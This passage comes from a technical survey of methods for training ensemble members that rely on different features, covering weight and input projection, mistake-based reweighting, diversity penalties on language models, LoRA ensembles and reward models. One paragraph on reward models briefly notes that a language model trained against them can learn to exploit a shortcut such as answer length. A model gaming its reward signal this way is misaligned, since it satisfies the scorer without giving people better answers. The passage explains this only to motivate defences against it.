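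| How members can evade it | Turn gradients towards directions absent from the data | Shrink activations (HSIC) or add large unused ones (CKA) | Exploit a weak discriminator |

Computing a similarity table for 256 images and 512 units takes about 34 million multiplications, far fewer than a ResNet-18 needs to process one full-size photograph. Training needs only first derivatives, so it avoids the difficulties that gradient penalties have with ReLU networks. Memory can be the tighter limit, because training has to store the activations of every member being compared.

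Conditioning on the label requires much larger batches. A random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes contains 32,640 pairs, but only about 33 share a class. With two classes, about half of all pairs do. When there are many classes, it makes sense to build each batch from only a few of them.

Small classifiers on a frozen feature extractor need a different approach because they all receive the same representation. Linear ones also have no hidden layer of their own, so a dependence penalty can act only on their outputs, though their input gradients can still differ.

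## Training models one after another

Most of the gradient-penalty experiments above trained all members at once. The alternative is to train one model, record what it used, prevent the next model from using it, and repeat until accuracy falls. Find-another-explanation and training with the CKA penalty both work this way. The record can be the earlier model's input gradients, the main directions in its weights, its activations, or the examples it misclassified.

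### Moving to the next pixel

Teney and colleagues started with a sequential version of their method and wrote the parallel version only as a baseline. To their surprise, the parallel version worked better, and despite much effort they could not get the sequential version to match it.

On the four-block collages, each new model used another pixel of the MNIST digit and never a completely different part of the image. This continued even through a very large number of models. The result was the same whether the penalty compared the new model with the previous one or with all earlier ones.

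Their explanation is that sequential training makes each model only marginally different from the one before, while training all the models at once with pairwise constraints can produce several good ones together. They call this an intuitive explanation and report no accuracy figures for the sequential version.

Penalizing gradient overlap with frozen models only weakly constrains the next model. Each block of a shrunken collage has 64 pixels, and models that respond to different single pixels already have orthogonal gradients. Dozens of models could therefore use the digit before the penalty forced one to use another block. If the penalty compares each model only with the one before it, the models can alternate between two of the digit's pixels indefinitely.

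This cannot be the whole explanation, because 32 models trained in parallel could also rely on 32 different pixels of the digit. Timing may also matter. In parallel training, the penalty acts before any member has come to rely on the digit, and it changes both members of an overlapping pair. In sequential training, the first model learns whatever features help it most and keeps relying on all of them. If it mixes sky and shape equally, the next model has nothing useful left to learn that is orthogonal to the first.

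### Removing directions from the weights

The classification loss can outweigh a penalty. Yunis instead makes it impossible for the next network to use certain directions. He starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

in which $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in its output that $v_i$ produces, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. In his other experiments, a few singular values grew much larger than the rest during training, and the networks' performance depended mostly on the leading ones. He therefore treats the leading directions as the features that the network has learned.

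The procedure for a small fully connected network is:

1. Train the network to convergence, typically for 2,000 passes through the data.
2. For every weight matrix except the last, add the three $v_i$ with the largest singular values to a matrix $V$, as columns.
3. Start a new network. At each training step, replace the gradient of each weight matrix by
$$\nabla W\,(I - VV^\top),$$
and project the weights themselves in the same way, since momentum could otherwise bring the removed directions back.
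4. Add the new network's leading directions to $V$ and repeat.

Suppose a layer receives the sky as its first input and the shape as its second, and the earlier network's leading direction was $(1,0)$. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix}\left(I - \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b\\ 0 & d\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights on the sky stay at zero, so no unit in the layer can respond to it.

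Yunis ran up to 50 rounds on MNIST-CIFAR, using a four-layer network with 256 units per hidden layer. In early rounds, exchanging the photographs had no effect on the predictions. In later rounds, it raised the error to above 70% according to his text, or to 60% and above according to a figure caption. Exchanging the digits caused nearly 100% error at first, but eventually less than 50%. The later networks therefore relied heavily on the photographs.

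The leading first-layer directions of the first network looked like digit detectors. Those of later networks picked out finer and finer strokes, and the photograph became important only when little of the digit remained. This resembles the pixel-by-pixel progress that Teney and colleagues saw, except that here the networks eventually moved on to the photograph. A likely reason is that each round permanently removes three directions, each of which can span the whole image. MNIST-CIFAR also has only one other feature to find, and nobody has tried the projection on the four-block collages.

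These results show that it is risky to stop adding networks when accuracy falls. Training error stayed near zero in every round, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. Validation error rose as the networks began to rely on the photographs, which are harder to classify. Stopping at the first rise would have missed the networks that used the photographs.

Yunis also tested whether the hidden layers of later networks contained more information about the photographs. He trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the combined middle-layer activations of five networks. Accuracy was 0.651 ± 0.005 for networks from early rounds and 0.693 ± 0.039 for networks from late ones. The difference is only slightly larger than the ± value for the late networks, but if the ± values are standard deviations over his five seeds, it is about 2.4 standard errors. That is suggestive but not conclusive,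 and much weaker evidence than the exchange tests.

### Why flattening the matrices fails

The projection stopped working when Yunis flattened each matrix into one long vector before removing the earlier directions. The networks then learned almost nothing about the photographs.

Removing one direction from a flattened 256-by-256 matrix puts one constraint on 65,536 numbers. Removing one input direction $v$ from the matrix itself requires $Wv=0$, which is 256 constraints, one for each unit in the layer. The flattened version also misses an obvious form of duplication. If the earlier network contains $uv^\top$ and the new one contains $u'v^\top$, the dot product of the flattened matrices is

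$$(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v),$$

which is zero whenever $u$ and $u'$ are orthogonal. Both networks can then read the same input direction $v$, such as the sky, as long as they pass it to different hidden units.

### Permuted copies in larger networks

The projection barely helped on ResNet-18 networks. Yunis trained ten networks in sequence on ten ImageNet classes, each round removing directions that made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. A linear classifier on the combined features reached an accuracy of 0.304 ± 0.003 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.298 ± 0.004 for an ensemble of networks trained from different seeds. The members' representations were about as similar to one another, as measured by CKA, as those of the ordinary ensemble.

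Yunis thinks the networks probably relearned permuted copies of the same features. If one network represents the sky in its first hidden unit and the next network represents it in its second, the two directions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are orthogonal, but the following layer only has to use the second unit instead of the first. CKA ignores the order of the units, so it would rate such networks as similar, and it did rate the trained networks as similar.

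He also suggests that if a vector has a few large entries and zeros elsewhere, a copy could keep the large entries and become orthogonal to the original through small negative values in the other positions. This does not work if the original's other entries are exactly zero, because changing them in the copy leaves the dot product the same. It works only if the products of the two vectors' small entries add up to a negative number that cancels the large entries' contribution to the dot product.

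Permutation is possible only in the hidden layers, because the order of the pixels is fixed. In the fully connected network, the first layer receives the whole image, so a removed direction can cover an entire digit. The first layer of a ResNet processes one small patch at a time, so a removed direction can be no more than an edge or a spot of colour. This may be another reason the method did not carry over.

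The projected networks all started from the same initial weights, while those in the ordinary ensemble started from different ones. The projection therefore produced about as much diversity as different seeds do, but the experiment does not show how much it would add if the networks also had different seeds.

### Projecting the inputs instead

Methods that change only the inputs avoid this problem with the hidden layers. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) remove the leading singular directions of the first network's first layer from every input, then train a second network on what remains. They call the method OrthoP.

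In the first layer, this is the same constraint Yunis imposes. If $WV=0$, then $Wx = W(I-VV^\top)x$, so projecting the weights is equivalent to projecting the inputs. Yunis criticises OrthoP for projecting without the singular vectors, but Morwani and colleagues do use them. The differences are that Yunis also projects the deeper layers and continues for many rounds.

Morwani and colleagues proved that OrthoP separates features under fairly strict conditions. The input components must be independent given the label. Exactly one component, the simple one, must separate the classes with a straight boundary, and at least one other must separate them with a more complex boundary. They showed that if an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges in training, and some technical conditions hold, all its hidden weights lie along the simple component. Removing that direction removes everything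 the first network used, so the second has to use the other components.

They tested the method on 2,048 features from a frozen ResNet-50, using networks with 100 hidden units. The networks depended on few directions in the feature space. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 91.9% on unmodified features and 91.5% when they kept three directions of each image's features and replaced the rest with another image's. When they replaced only those three directions, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

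The table compares an OrthoP pair with a pair trained independently. "Separate mistakes" is the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network does not make. The first dataset contains two ImageNet classes and the second contains ten. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | First network's accuracy | Second network's accuracy after projection | Separate mistakes, independent pair | Separate mistakes, OrthoP pair |
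|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 93.4 | 91.4 | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 79.7 | 71.9 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| Waterbirds | 90.3 | 89.9 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 99.7 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 ± 7.9 |

The OrthoP pairs differ more than the independent pairs, but they still share most of their mistakes. On MNIST-CIFAR the networks make so few mistakes that the measure is unreliable, and its spread across runs is larger than its average. The correlation between the two networks' outputs within each class is a better indicator there, and it fell from 0.998 to 0.787.

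None of these figures shows that the second network relied on the intended feature. The Waterbirds accuracy is an average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Most water birds in that data appear on water, so a network that detected only the background would also score well. Averaging the two networks' outputs gave much better accuracy when Morwani and colleagues added random noise to the features, but that test does not show whether a network uses the bird or the background.

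The method also depends on how training starts. With a common type of initialisation, the first layer's weights never concentrated in a few directions, so the leading singular vectors were no longer a good record of what the network used. Morwani and colleagues then had to search for a projection $P$ that minimised

$$\ell\big(f(Px),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f((I-P)x),\text{uniform}\big).$$

The first term keeps the predictions correct when the network is given only the recorded directions. The second pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes when the network is given only the remaining directions. Anyone using the faster version should check that the singular values fall off sharply.

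### Learning from earlier mistakes

An earlier model's mistakes can show where its feature fails, without any record of gradients or weights. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) uses these mistakes in a method called Bonsai. After training the first model normally, Bonsai splits the data into the examples that model got right and those it got wrong. The second model minimises the average loss on whichever group it currently does worse on. Each further round adds two groups, based on the latest model's results.

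On their version of coloured digits, the label matches the digit for 75% of the images and the colour for about 85%. Suppose the first model relies on colour and gets 8,500 of 10,000 images right. A second colour model would score 100% on those images and 0% on the other 1,500. A digit model would score 75% on both groups, because errors in the two features are independent. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore favours the digit.

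The final step is to train one network to reproduce the predictions of all the models, with a separate linear output layer for each, so that its features combine those learned in the different rounds. Zhang and colleagues froze these features and trained a new classifier on them. The table gives accuracy on Camelyon17's test hospital, averaged over five seeds, with settings tuned on images from the training hospitals.

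| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Round 1 (ordinary training) | 66.6% ± 9.8 |
| Round 2 | 73.2% ± 5.7 |
| Round 3 | 61.8% ± 10.2 |
| New classifier on features from two rounds | 78.2% ± 2.6 |
| New classifier on features from three rounds | 72.9% ± 5.3 |

Combining two rounds worked better than any single round and made the results more consistent. The third round found weaker features, which took up space in a network of fixed size. So more rounds are not always better, even when the user keeps all the models.

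Assuming that the second model is the right one is also risky. Zhang and colleagues made another version of the coloured digits in which the digit predicts the label better than the colour does. A method that looks for the second-easiest feature scored 70.9% on the original version but only 51.0% on this one. Classifiers trained on the combined Bonsai features scored 71.7% to 84.0% on the new version, but ordinary training on these features reached only 35.6% on the original, because colour was still the better predictor in the training data.

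Like boosting, Bonsai cannot help with a perfect shortcut, because the first model makes no mistakes. On the bird photographs, that model would be the sky detector. Zhang and colleagues argue that further rounds are unnecessary when the first model already predicts perfectly in every training environment.

Bonsai's published algorithm keeps every example but weights them differently for later models. If a shortcut fails on 100 of 10,000 images, those 100 can count as much as the other 9,900, and a network could memorise them. Yunis objects that later models train on ever smaller datasets, which can introduce new shortcuts. The datasets don't literally shrink, but the concern still applies to the weighting. Zhang and colleagues limit the problem by stopping training when validation results show overfitting.

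Yunis tried a gentler version on language models. He multiplied the loss on each token (a word or part of a word) by $1+\gamma(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that an earlier model gave to the correct token. The ensemble's loss on text from a different source was 7.66, compared with 7.68 ± 0.02 for models from different seeds. Giving extra weight only to the worst-predicted tokens resulted in a loss of 7.65, so neither version brought a clear gain.

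### Decorrelating time-series networks

In *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*, Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve ordinary accuracy. They considered using earlier networks' mistakes, but their networks reached 100% training accuracy on most datasets, which left few mistakes to learn from.

They also tried making the convolutional filters of different networks orthogonal. This often shifted the patterns the networks detected without making their activations different. For example, the filters $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ are orthogonal, but both detect a sudden drop, at positions two time steps apart. The permuted features in the ResNet experiment have the same problem.

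They therefore penalised similar activations in the last convolutional layer. If $F_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ in the new network and $G_j$ that of channel $j$ in an earlier, frozen one, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\left|\frac{F_i\cdot G_j}{\|F_i\|\,\|G_j\|}\right|,$$

averaged over all earlier networks. The total loss gives the penalty and the cross-entropy equal weight.

If $i$ and $j$ number the channels, as the description suggests, the condition $i\neq j$ means that the penalty never compares channels with the same number. A new network could then copy an earlier one exactly and receive no penalty, provided that the earlier network's channels were orthogonal to one another. Anyone reimplementing the method should include the pairs with $i=j$.

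On the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, four networks trained in sequence were significantly more accurate than four trained independently, and about as accurate as five. With only two networks, the gain was marginal. With the penalty, the activations of the first two networks differed more on 90 datasets and less on 32. In a plot of the learned filters, the fifth network's filters resembled the second's, and Abdullayev and colleagues suggest that the earlier networks had already found most of the useful features. These are ordinary test sets, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the networks avoid shortcuts.

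### Choosing between the two

Parallel training is the better default when applying a gradient penalty to small classifiers. The only direct comparison, by Teney and colleagues, favours it, and dozens of these classifiers fit in memory at once. The user must choose the number of members beforehand, but retraining such small models with a different number takes little time.

Large networks may have to be trained sequentially because memory is limited, but sequential training does not always save computation. Storing one model's input gradients for the 51,200 collages takes about 52 megabytes. For the 1.28 million full-size photographs in ImageNet, it would take about 770 gigabytes, and random cropping would make the stored gradients invalid. The alternative is to recompute the gradients of all earlier models for every batch. If each of ten models trains on one batch, this takes 55 gradient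 computations, compared with ten when the models train in parallel. Comparing each new model with one randomly chosen predecessor, as Yunis does with CKA, lowers the 55 to 19.

Training in sequence also helps when the penalty is on predictions, because frozen models cannot develop offsets that cancel those of a new model. Yunis trained his language models in sequence for this reason, and D-BAT does so for stability. This protection matters less for a gradient penalty if each member keeps its own classification loss.

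Sequential training also lets an expert inspect each model before deciding whether to train another. Inspection is a better basis for stopping than validation accuracy, but it works only if later models use new features. If the first few models all respond to different parts of the same digit, switching to parallel training or removing whole directions makes more sense than adding more models.

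## Applying the penalties to large and pretrained networks

Most of the gains from gradient penalties so far come from very small networks or from small classifiers on top of a frozen feature extractor. Both setups avoid computing second derivatives through a full-size network. Teney and colleagues used frozen extractors because they lacked computing power, and they had not tried whole ResNets as ensemble members.

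### Small classifiers on frozen features

The Biased Activity Recognition dataset contains photographs of six activities. The training images show each activity in its usual setting, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show it in another, such as climbing on ice. Both the person and the setting predict the label in the training images, but only the person does in the test images.

Teney and colleagues trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 512 units on features from a frozen ResNet-50. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with 64 members unless otherwise noted. The researchers used the test labels to pick the best member and to tune every penalty in the table.

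| Training | Average member | All members combined | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Penalty on squared gradient length | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Penalty on squared logits | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 members | 64.9 | 65.9 | 66.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 64 members | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

The best member scored 2.2 points higher than the best ordinary member. But two simpler penalties, which never compare members with each other, came within 0.1 points of that result, less than the variation between runs. Comparing members would therefore add almost nothing for someone keeping a single model, but it would add 0.9 points over the better of the simple penalties when all 64 are combined.

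The penalty also didn't widen the gap between the best member and the average the way it had on the collages. The gap was 2.9 points without the penalty and 2.7 points with it, so the whole collection improved together. Teney and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. Ordinary training already returns the simplest solutions, so members that move away from them can only become more complex, and on these photographs the more complex solutions happen to be better. They warn that this will not hold for every dataset.

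PACS contains images of seven object classes in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Members are trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the three training styles, then froze it and trained 64 classifiers on its features. With the penalty, the best member's accuracy, averaged over the four test styles, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Cartoons gained most, from 78.7% to 81.1%, and photographs stayed at 96.2%. Combining all the penalised members gave 82.5%, slightly less than the 82.9% of an average member, so the gain depends on selecting a good member.

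Choosing the best of 64 models by test score partly selects for luck. To check for this, Teney and colleagues took the model that did best on paintings and used it, with no further training, to detect horses and people in another image collection, VLCS. Its AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.746 for the best model from different seeds and at most 0.763 for the simpler penalties. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that comparing members helps, although the test covers only two classes and the paper doesn't report how much its results vary between runs.

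### Training the extractor as well

A classifier on frozen features can use only the information that the extractor has kept. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, the frozen network had kept more than its own classifier used, but if an extractor never learned to represent shape, no classifier on its features can detect shape. One possible remedy is to train the extractor along with the members. The objective in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* includes optimising the extractor's weights, although the experiments on photographs kept them fixed.

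In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues explain why this doesn't work. The extractor can copy one feature into several channels, and each member can then read a different copy. Let $s(x)$ measure how blue the sky is, and suppose the extractor learns to output

$$h(x) = \big(s(x),\,s(x)\big).$$

If one member uses $h_1$ and the other $h_2$, their gradients with respect to the features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the penalty is zero. Their gradients with respect to the pixels are both $\nabla s(x)$, so the squared cosine between those is 1. A frozen extractor may already contain such duplicates, but training cannot add any.

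Comparing the gradients at the pixels would detect the copies, but it would require the second derivatives that the frozen extractor was meant to avoid. Fine-tuning the extractor first and then freezing it, as on PACS, takes less computation. But ordinary fine-tuning has the same simplicity bias as other training, so it may strengthen the shortcut in the features before the members are trained on them.

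### How little seeds change a small classifier

Different seeds produce much less variety among classifiers on a shared feature extractor than among whole networks. A linear classifier with cross-entropy loss and weight decay has only one best set of weights, so every seed leads to the same classifier. On Camelyon17, test accuracy varied by 18 points across the ten networks that differed only in their seed, but by only about 0.1 points across linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of one of those networks.

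Classifiers with hidden layers can reach different solutions, but those solutions may be similar. On PACS, averaging 64 such classifiers trained from different seeds gave 82.0% accuracy, the same as a single one, which suggests that they made nearly the same mistakes. A diversity penalty can therefore help these classifiers more than it helps whole networks, which already differ a good deal when only the seed changes.

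### Plain ensembles of whole networks

For whole networks, the baseline is an ensemble trained from different seeds. Yunis builds on 2023 work by Zhang and Bottou, which compared one wide network with an ensemble of narrower ones that had the same total number of parameters. The two did about equally well on the original task, but the ensemble's features were substantially better for training a linear classifier on a related task. This result held for several architectures and for networks trained without labels.

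In the CIFAR-100 test described earlier, Yunis also got better features from ten ResNet-18 networks with 11 million parameters each than from one network with 181 million. The ensemble had fewer parameters in total, so parameter count can't explain the improvement, though the linear classifier may have benefited from having more features. Training with different seeds still doesn't help when one feature is much simpler than the rest, as on MNIST-CIFAR.

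Whether a plain ensemble of language models does better than a larger single model depends on the text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs and triples of models with larger single models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. On ordinary text, most ensembles did worse than the single model, though the gap generally shrank as the models grew. Many ensembles did better on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs, which some of the models had seen little of.

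They measure disagreement by the spread, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction. Their fits imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the spread by 17 to 37% and the error that all members share by 32 to 53%. The figures for shared error depend on an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach. Averaging therefore removes a larger fraction of the avoidable error as models grow, but it does not remove error caused by a shortcut that every member uses.

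### Penalties on small language models

Yunis tested whether diversity penalties improve on plain ensembles of language models. He trained six small eight-layer transformers one after another, each for ten passes over BabiStories, a collection of simple stories. He then averaged their predictions and measured the loss on Simple English Wikipedia, which has a similar vocabulary but very different topics. The table gives each penalty's result at the best settings he found, with ± values from five seeds.

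| Training | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA penalty on activations | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| Four other versions of the CKA penalty | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Negative correlation, all possible tokens | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Negative correlation, correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| Extra weight on tokens an earlier model predicted badly | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| Extra weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure about | 7.65 ± 0.03 |

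No penalty made a clear difference. The largest reduction in loss was 0.03, and even that comparison favors the penalties, because Yunis tuned them and a plain ensemble has no penalty to tune. Two of his tables also report different losses, 7.65 and 7.68, for the same set of models with the same equal weighting, a discrepancy as large as the biggest gain. Weighting the members according to how confident they were or how far they disagreed with the rest didn't help either.

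On the Wikipedia articles, the penalties did not improve on plain ensembles, although the thesis chapter opens by stating that the benefits of diverse feature learning extend to language modelling. According to the text, the plain ensembles beat a single model three times as wide, but the tables give no loss for the wide model.

A loss of 7.68, if it is in nats, means the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The models could barely predict the Wikipedia text, so the test may be too hard to show what a more varied ensemble had learned. The result is good evidence against large gains in this setting, but weak evidence about language models in general.

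### Different activations, same behaviour

The CKA penalty is the most informative of these failures because it had worked on images. On language models, it made the members' activations less similar. But unlike on images, the gradients of the prediction loss at each layer stayed as similar between members as in a plain ensemble. Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted.

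The unused brightness unit described earlier would lower CKA but leave the gradients as similar as before, because the next layer does not use it and the loss gradient with respect to it is therefore zero. Comparing gradients is a useful check on any penalty that acts on activations.

Yunis suggests that language modeling leaves a network less freedom than image classification does. An image network can label all its training images correctly and still rearrange its activations, whereas a language model never reaches zero loss and needs most of its capacity for the task. A useful kind of difference between ensemble members then reduces accuracy more than a useless kind does.

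The way he computed CKA may also have contributed. The basic version treats a whole sequence as one example. With the sizes given in the chapter, a batch has 64 examples of 256 × 768 = 196,608 numbers each. (An appendix gives somewhat different sizes.) If two members' activations were unrelated random noise in that many dimensions, different sequences would have almost no similarity within either member. Both similarity tables would then be close to multiples of the identity matrix, and CKA would be close to 1. For $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each, the expected score is roughly

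$$\frac{1}{1+n/d}.$$

So the penalty could be high even for members with nothing in common, and the easiest way to lower it is to let a few directions dominate the activations. Another version treats each token as a separate example, which gives 16,384 examples of 768 numbers each and an expected score for random noise of about 0.04. This largely removes the bias, but the loss was still 7.69, so the bias alone doesn't explain the failure.

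Yunis also tried two other variants, but neither helped. One penalised only the most similar pair of layers, in case members moved the same features to different depths. The other compared the activations after a new random projection at each step.

### Rewarding a copy for disagreeing

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained transformers that predict text one byte at a time. After five eighths of the training, they copied the model. They continued training the original as usual, and trained the copy on the remaining text in a different order, with a reward for disagreeing with the original. This method penalises similar predictions, so their result is not direct evidence about gradient penalties.

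Let $q_P$ and $q_B$ be the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the next byte. The copy minimises

$$L(q_B)-2\lambda s, \qquad s=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_y\sqrt{q_P(y)\,q_B(y)}\Big],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy and $s$ is the spread of the pair. If only two bytes are possible and the models give them probabilities of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$, the sum is 0.935 and the spread is 0.067 nats. Identical predictions have a spread of zero.

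The spread equals the pair's average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction, provided that one combines them by the normalised geometric mean. Substituting this at $\lambda=1$ gives

$$L(q_B)-2\Big(\tfrac12 L(q_P)+\tfrac12 L(q_B)-L_{\text{pair}}\Big)=2L_{\text{pair}}-L(q_P).$$

The copy's own loss cancels and the copy cannot affect $L(q_P)$, so it is trained only to improve the pair, as a member is under negative correlation learning at a strength of 1.

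The table shows how this changed each pair on held-out text, compared with a pair whose copy got no reward. All changes are in thousandths of a bit per byte, and a positive number in the last two columns means the pair improved.

| Parameters (millions) | Spread, relative to no reward | Rise in spread | Rise in members' average loss | Gain, geometric mean | Gain, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
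| 2.8 | 2.7 times | 12.9 | 12.2 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| 6.5 | 2.6 times | 11.3 | 10.5 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| 21.4 | 2.4 times | 9.3 | 9.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| 50.7 | 2.3 times | 8.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The reward more than doubled the disagreement between members, but their higher loss offset 93 to 106% of the added spread. Every pair got worse with the ordinary mean, which most people use. Like the large image classifiers that Abe and colleagues tested, these models could disagree more only by predicting worse.

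Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the penalty pointless, which is fair at this strength. They tried weaker rewards only in the smallest model, where these did slightly better. At $\lambda=0.5$ the higher loss offset about 73% of the added spread, and the pair improved by 0.9 thousandths of a bit with the geometric mean and 0.7 with the arithmetic mean. These gains are tiny compared with the 22.8 thousandths gained by training two models separately from the start.

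The reward is less able to separate two models that share most of their training. At the moment of copying, the models make identical predictions and the slope of the spread is zero, as it is for the squared cosine of two identical gradients. They begin to separate only because they see the text in different orders. The study used one run per size. Its held-out text was of the same kind as the training text, so it doesn't test whether the copy gave up a shortcut.

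### Ensembles of adapters

Few people can train several large language models from scratch, so most ensembles start from one pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction $BA$, so the model uses $W+BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows, so each ensemble member learns 16,000 new numbers per matrix instead of a million.

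Members that share their early training lose much of their variety. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that branching halfway through training removes about 63% of the spread that two separately trained models would have. They also branched five larger models after five eighths of the training. Pairs that continued training all their weights kept 25 to 38% of the spread, while pairs of LoRA adapters kept 9 to 18%. The combined prediction of two adapters was also worse than that of a single model that continued training all its weights. They chose the adapters' learning rate using only the smallest of these models, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

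These adapters continued the original training, which is not how people usually use them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) found good diversity and calibration in LoRA ensembles for classification. Mühlematter and colleagues compared those ensembles with ones whose members were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network and already had much in common.

An even smaller correction can be enough for good calibration. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, split each pretrained weight matrix into its singular directions and give every member its own strengths for them:

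$$W^{(m)} = U\Sigma^{(m)}V^\top.$$

The directions in $U$ and $V$ stay fixed. Each member starts with its strengths randomly changed by about 1%, and training then adjusts them further. This adds less than 1% to the number of parameters, and the reported results are comparable to those of a full ensemble on image and text models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Such members could in principle rely on different features. If one direction in $V$ encoded the sky and another the shape, a member could ignore either one by setting its strength to zero. But the loss is just the average of the members' cross-entropies, so it does not reward a member for ignoring the sky.

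Neither of these methods includes a diversity term, and adding one raises problems. Requiring the $A$ matrices of two LoRA members to respond to orthogonal directions is easy and makes their corrections different, but both members can still use the sky through the fixed matrix $W$, which passes every direction on. A penalty on the input gradients of the whole model would account for $W$. However, LoRA training usually starts with $B=0$, so all members begin as the same model, where the gradient of the squared cosine is zero. The members would need different starting points before the penalty could act.

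### Reward models

Such ensembles are commonly used as reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The language model is then trained to get high scores, so if the reward model relies on a shortcut, such as answer length, the language model can learn to exploit it. Many methods therefore train several reward models and lower the score when the models disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists versions that use different seeds, resampled data, small heads on a shared network, or LoRA adapters.

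A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and its loss depends only on the difference between their two scores. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. If one ensemble member scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11, both score the first answer 2 points higher, but a measure of disagreement based on the scores would be large. A reward for diversity would encourage members to add different constants, much as joint training encouraged the cancelling offsets that Jeffares and colleagues found.

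In *RewardUQ*, the training loss for ensembles of small heads limits the problem by penalising the squared sum of the two scores. That squared sum is 16 here for the first member and 576 for the second, so both members move towards scores of 1 and −1.

Another term penalises the distance between each head's weights and its own starting weights, which keeps the heads different without comparing them. In the two-feature bird example, a linear head fits the training photographs if $w_1+w_2=1$. Ordinary weight decay pulls every head towards $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. With a weak pull towards the starting weights instead, a head that starts at $(0.8, 0)$ ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$, and one that starts at $(-0.1, 0.9)$ ends at $(0, 1)$. Both heads fit the training photographs, but they give the pigeon on the pavement scores of $-0.8$ and $1$. The term preserves initial differences wherever the data don't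 determine the weights, but it doesn't create new ones, so heads with similar starting weights stay similar.

According to *RewardUQ*, the size and initialisation of the pretrained model affect the quality of the uncertainty estimates more than other design choices do. Starting from a model already tuned for scoring answers would have improved much of the earlier work. Someone building an ensemble should probably choose the model's size and initialisation before trying a diversity term.

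### Gradient penalties on a whole language model

None of these language-model experiments penalised input gradients. The failures on text involved penalties on activations and predictions, so they don't show what a gradient penalty would do. Researchers have applied gradient penalties to whole convolutional networks, as described earlier, but mostly to resist attacks.

For text, the gradient has to be taken with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, because the token itself cannot be changed slightly. If each member learns its own embeddings, a member can rotate them all and undo the rotation in later layers. In two dimensions, if one of two identical members rotates its embeddings by 90 degrees in this way, their gradients become orthogonal although their predictions stay the same. All members should therefore share one fixed table of embeddings.

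A language model also makes a prediction at every position, and each prediction has its own gradient with respect to all the earlier tokens. Computing all these gradients for a sequence of 128 tokens takes about 128 backward passes per member. Summing the predictions first would take only one pass, but gradients from different positions could then cancel. Picking one random position per sequence avoids both problems but makes the penalty noisier.

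The choice of test matters as much. Text in which a known shortcut stops working would be a better first test for a gradient penalty than the average loss on ordinary text, because a model can lower that loss without giving up any shortcut. Neither Yunis nor Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used such text, but Vasudeva and colleagues tested their penalty on dependence with the sentence pairs and toxic comments described earlier, and it helped on both.

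## Checking what the members use and choosing among them

A low penalty shows only that training has minimised the penalty. Finding out whether the members use different features takes several further checks, starting with the easiest.

### Whether each member fits the data

The first check compares each member's loss and accuracy, on the training data and on ordinary validation data, with those of a network trained alone. A member that guesses can have a gradient unlike any other member's, so it lowers the penalty without adding anything useful.

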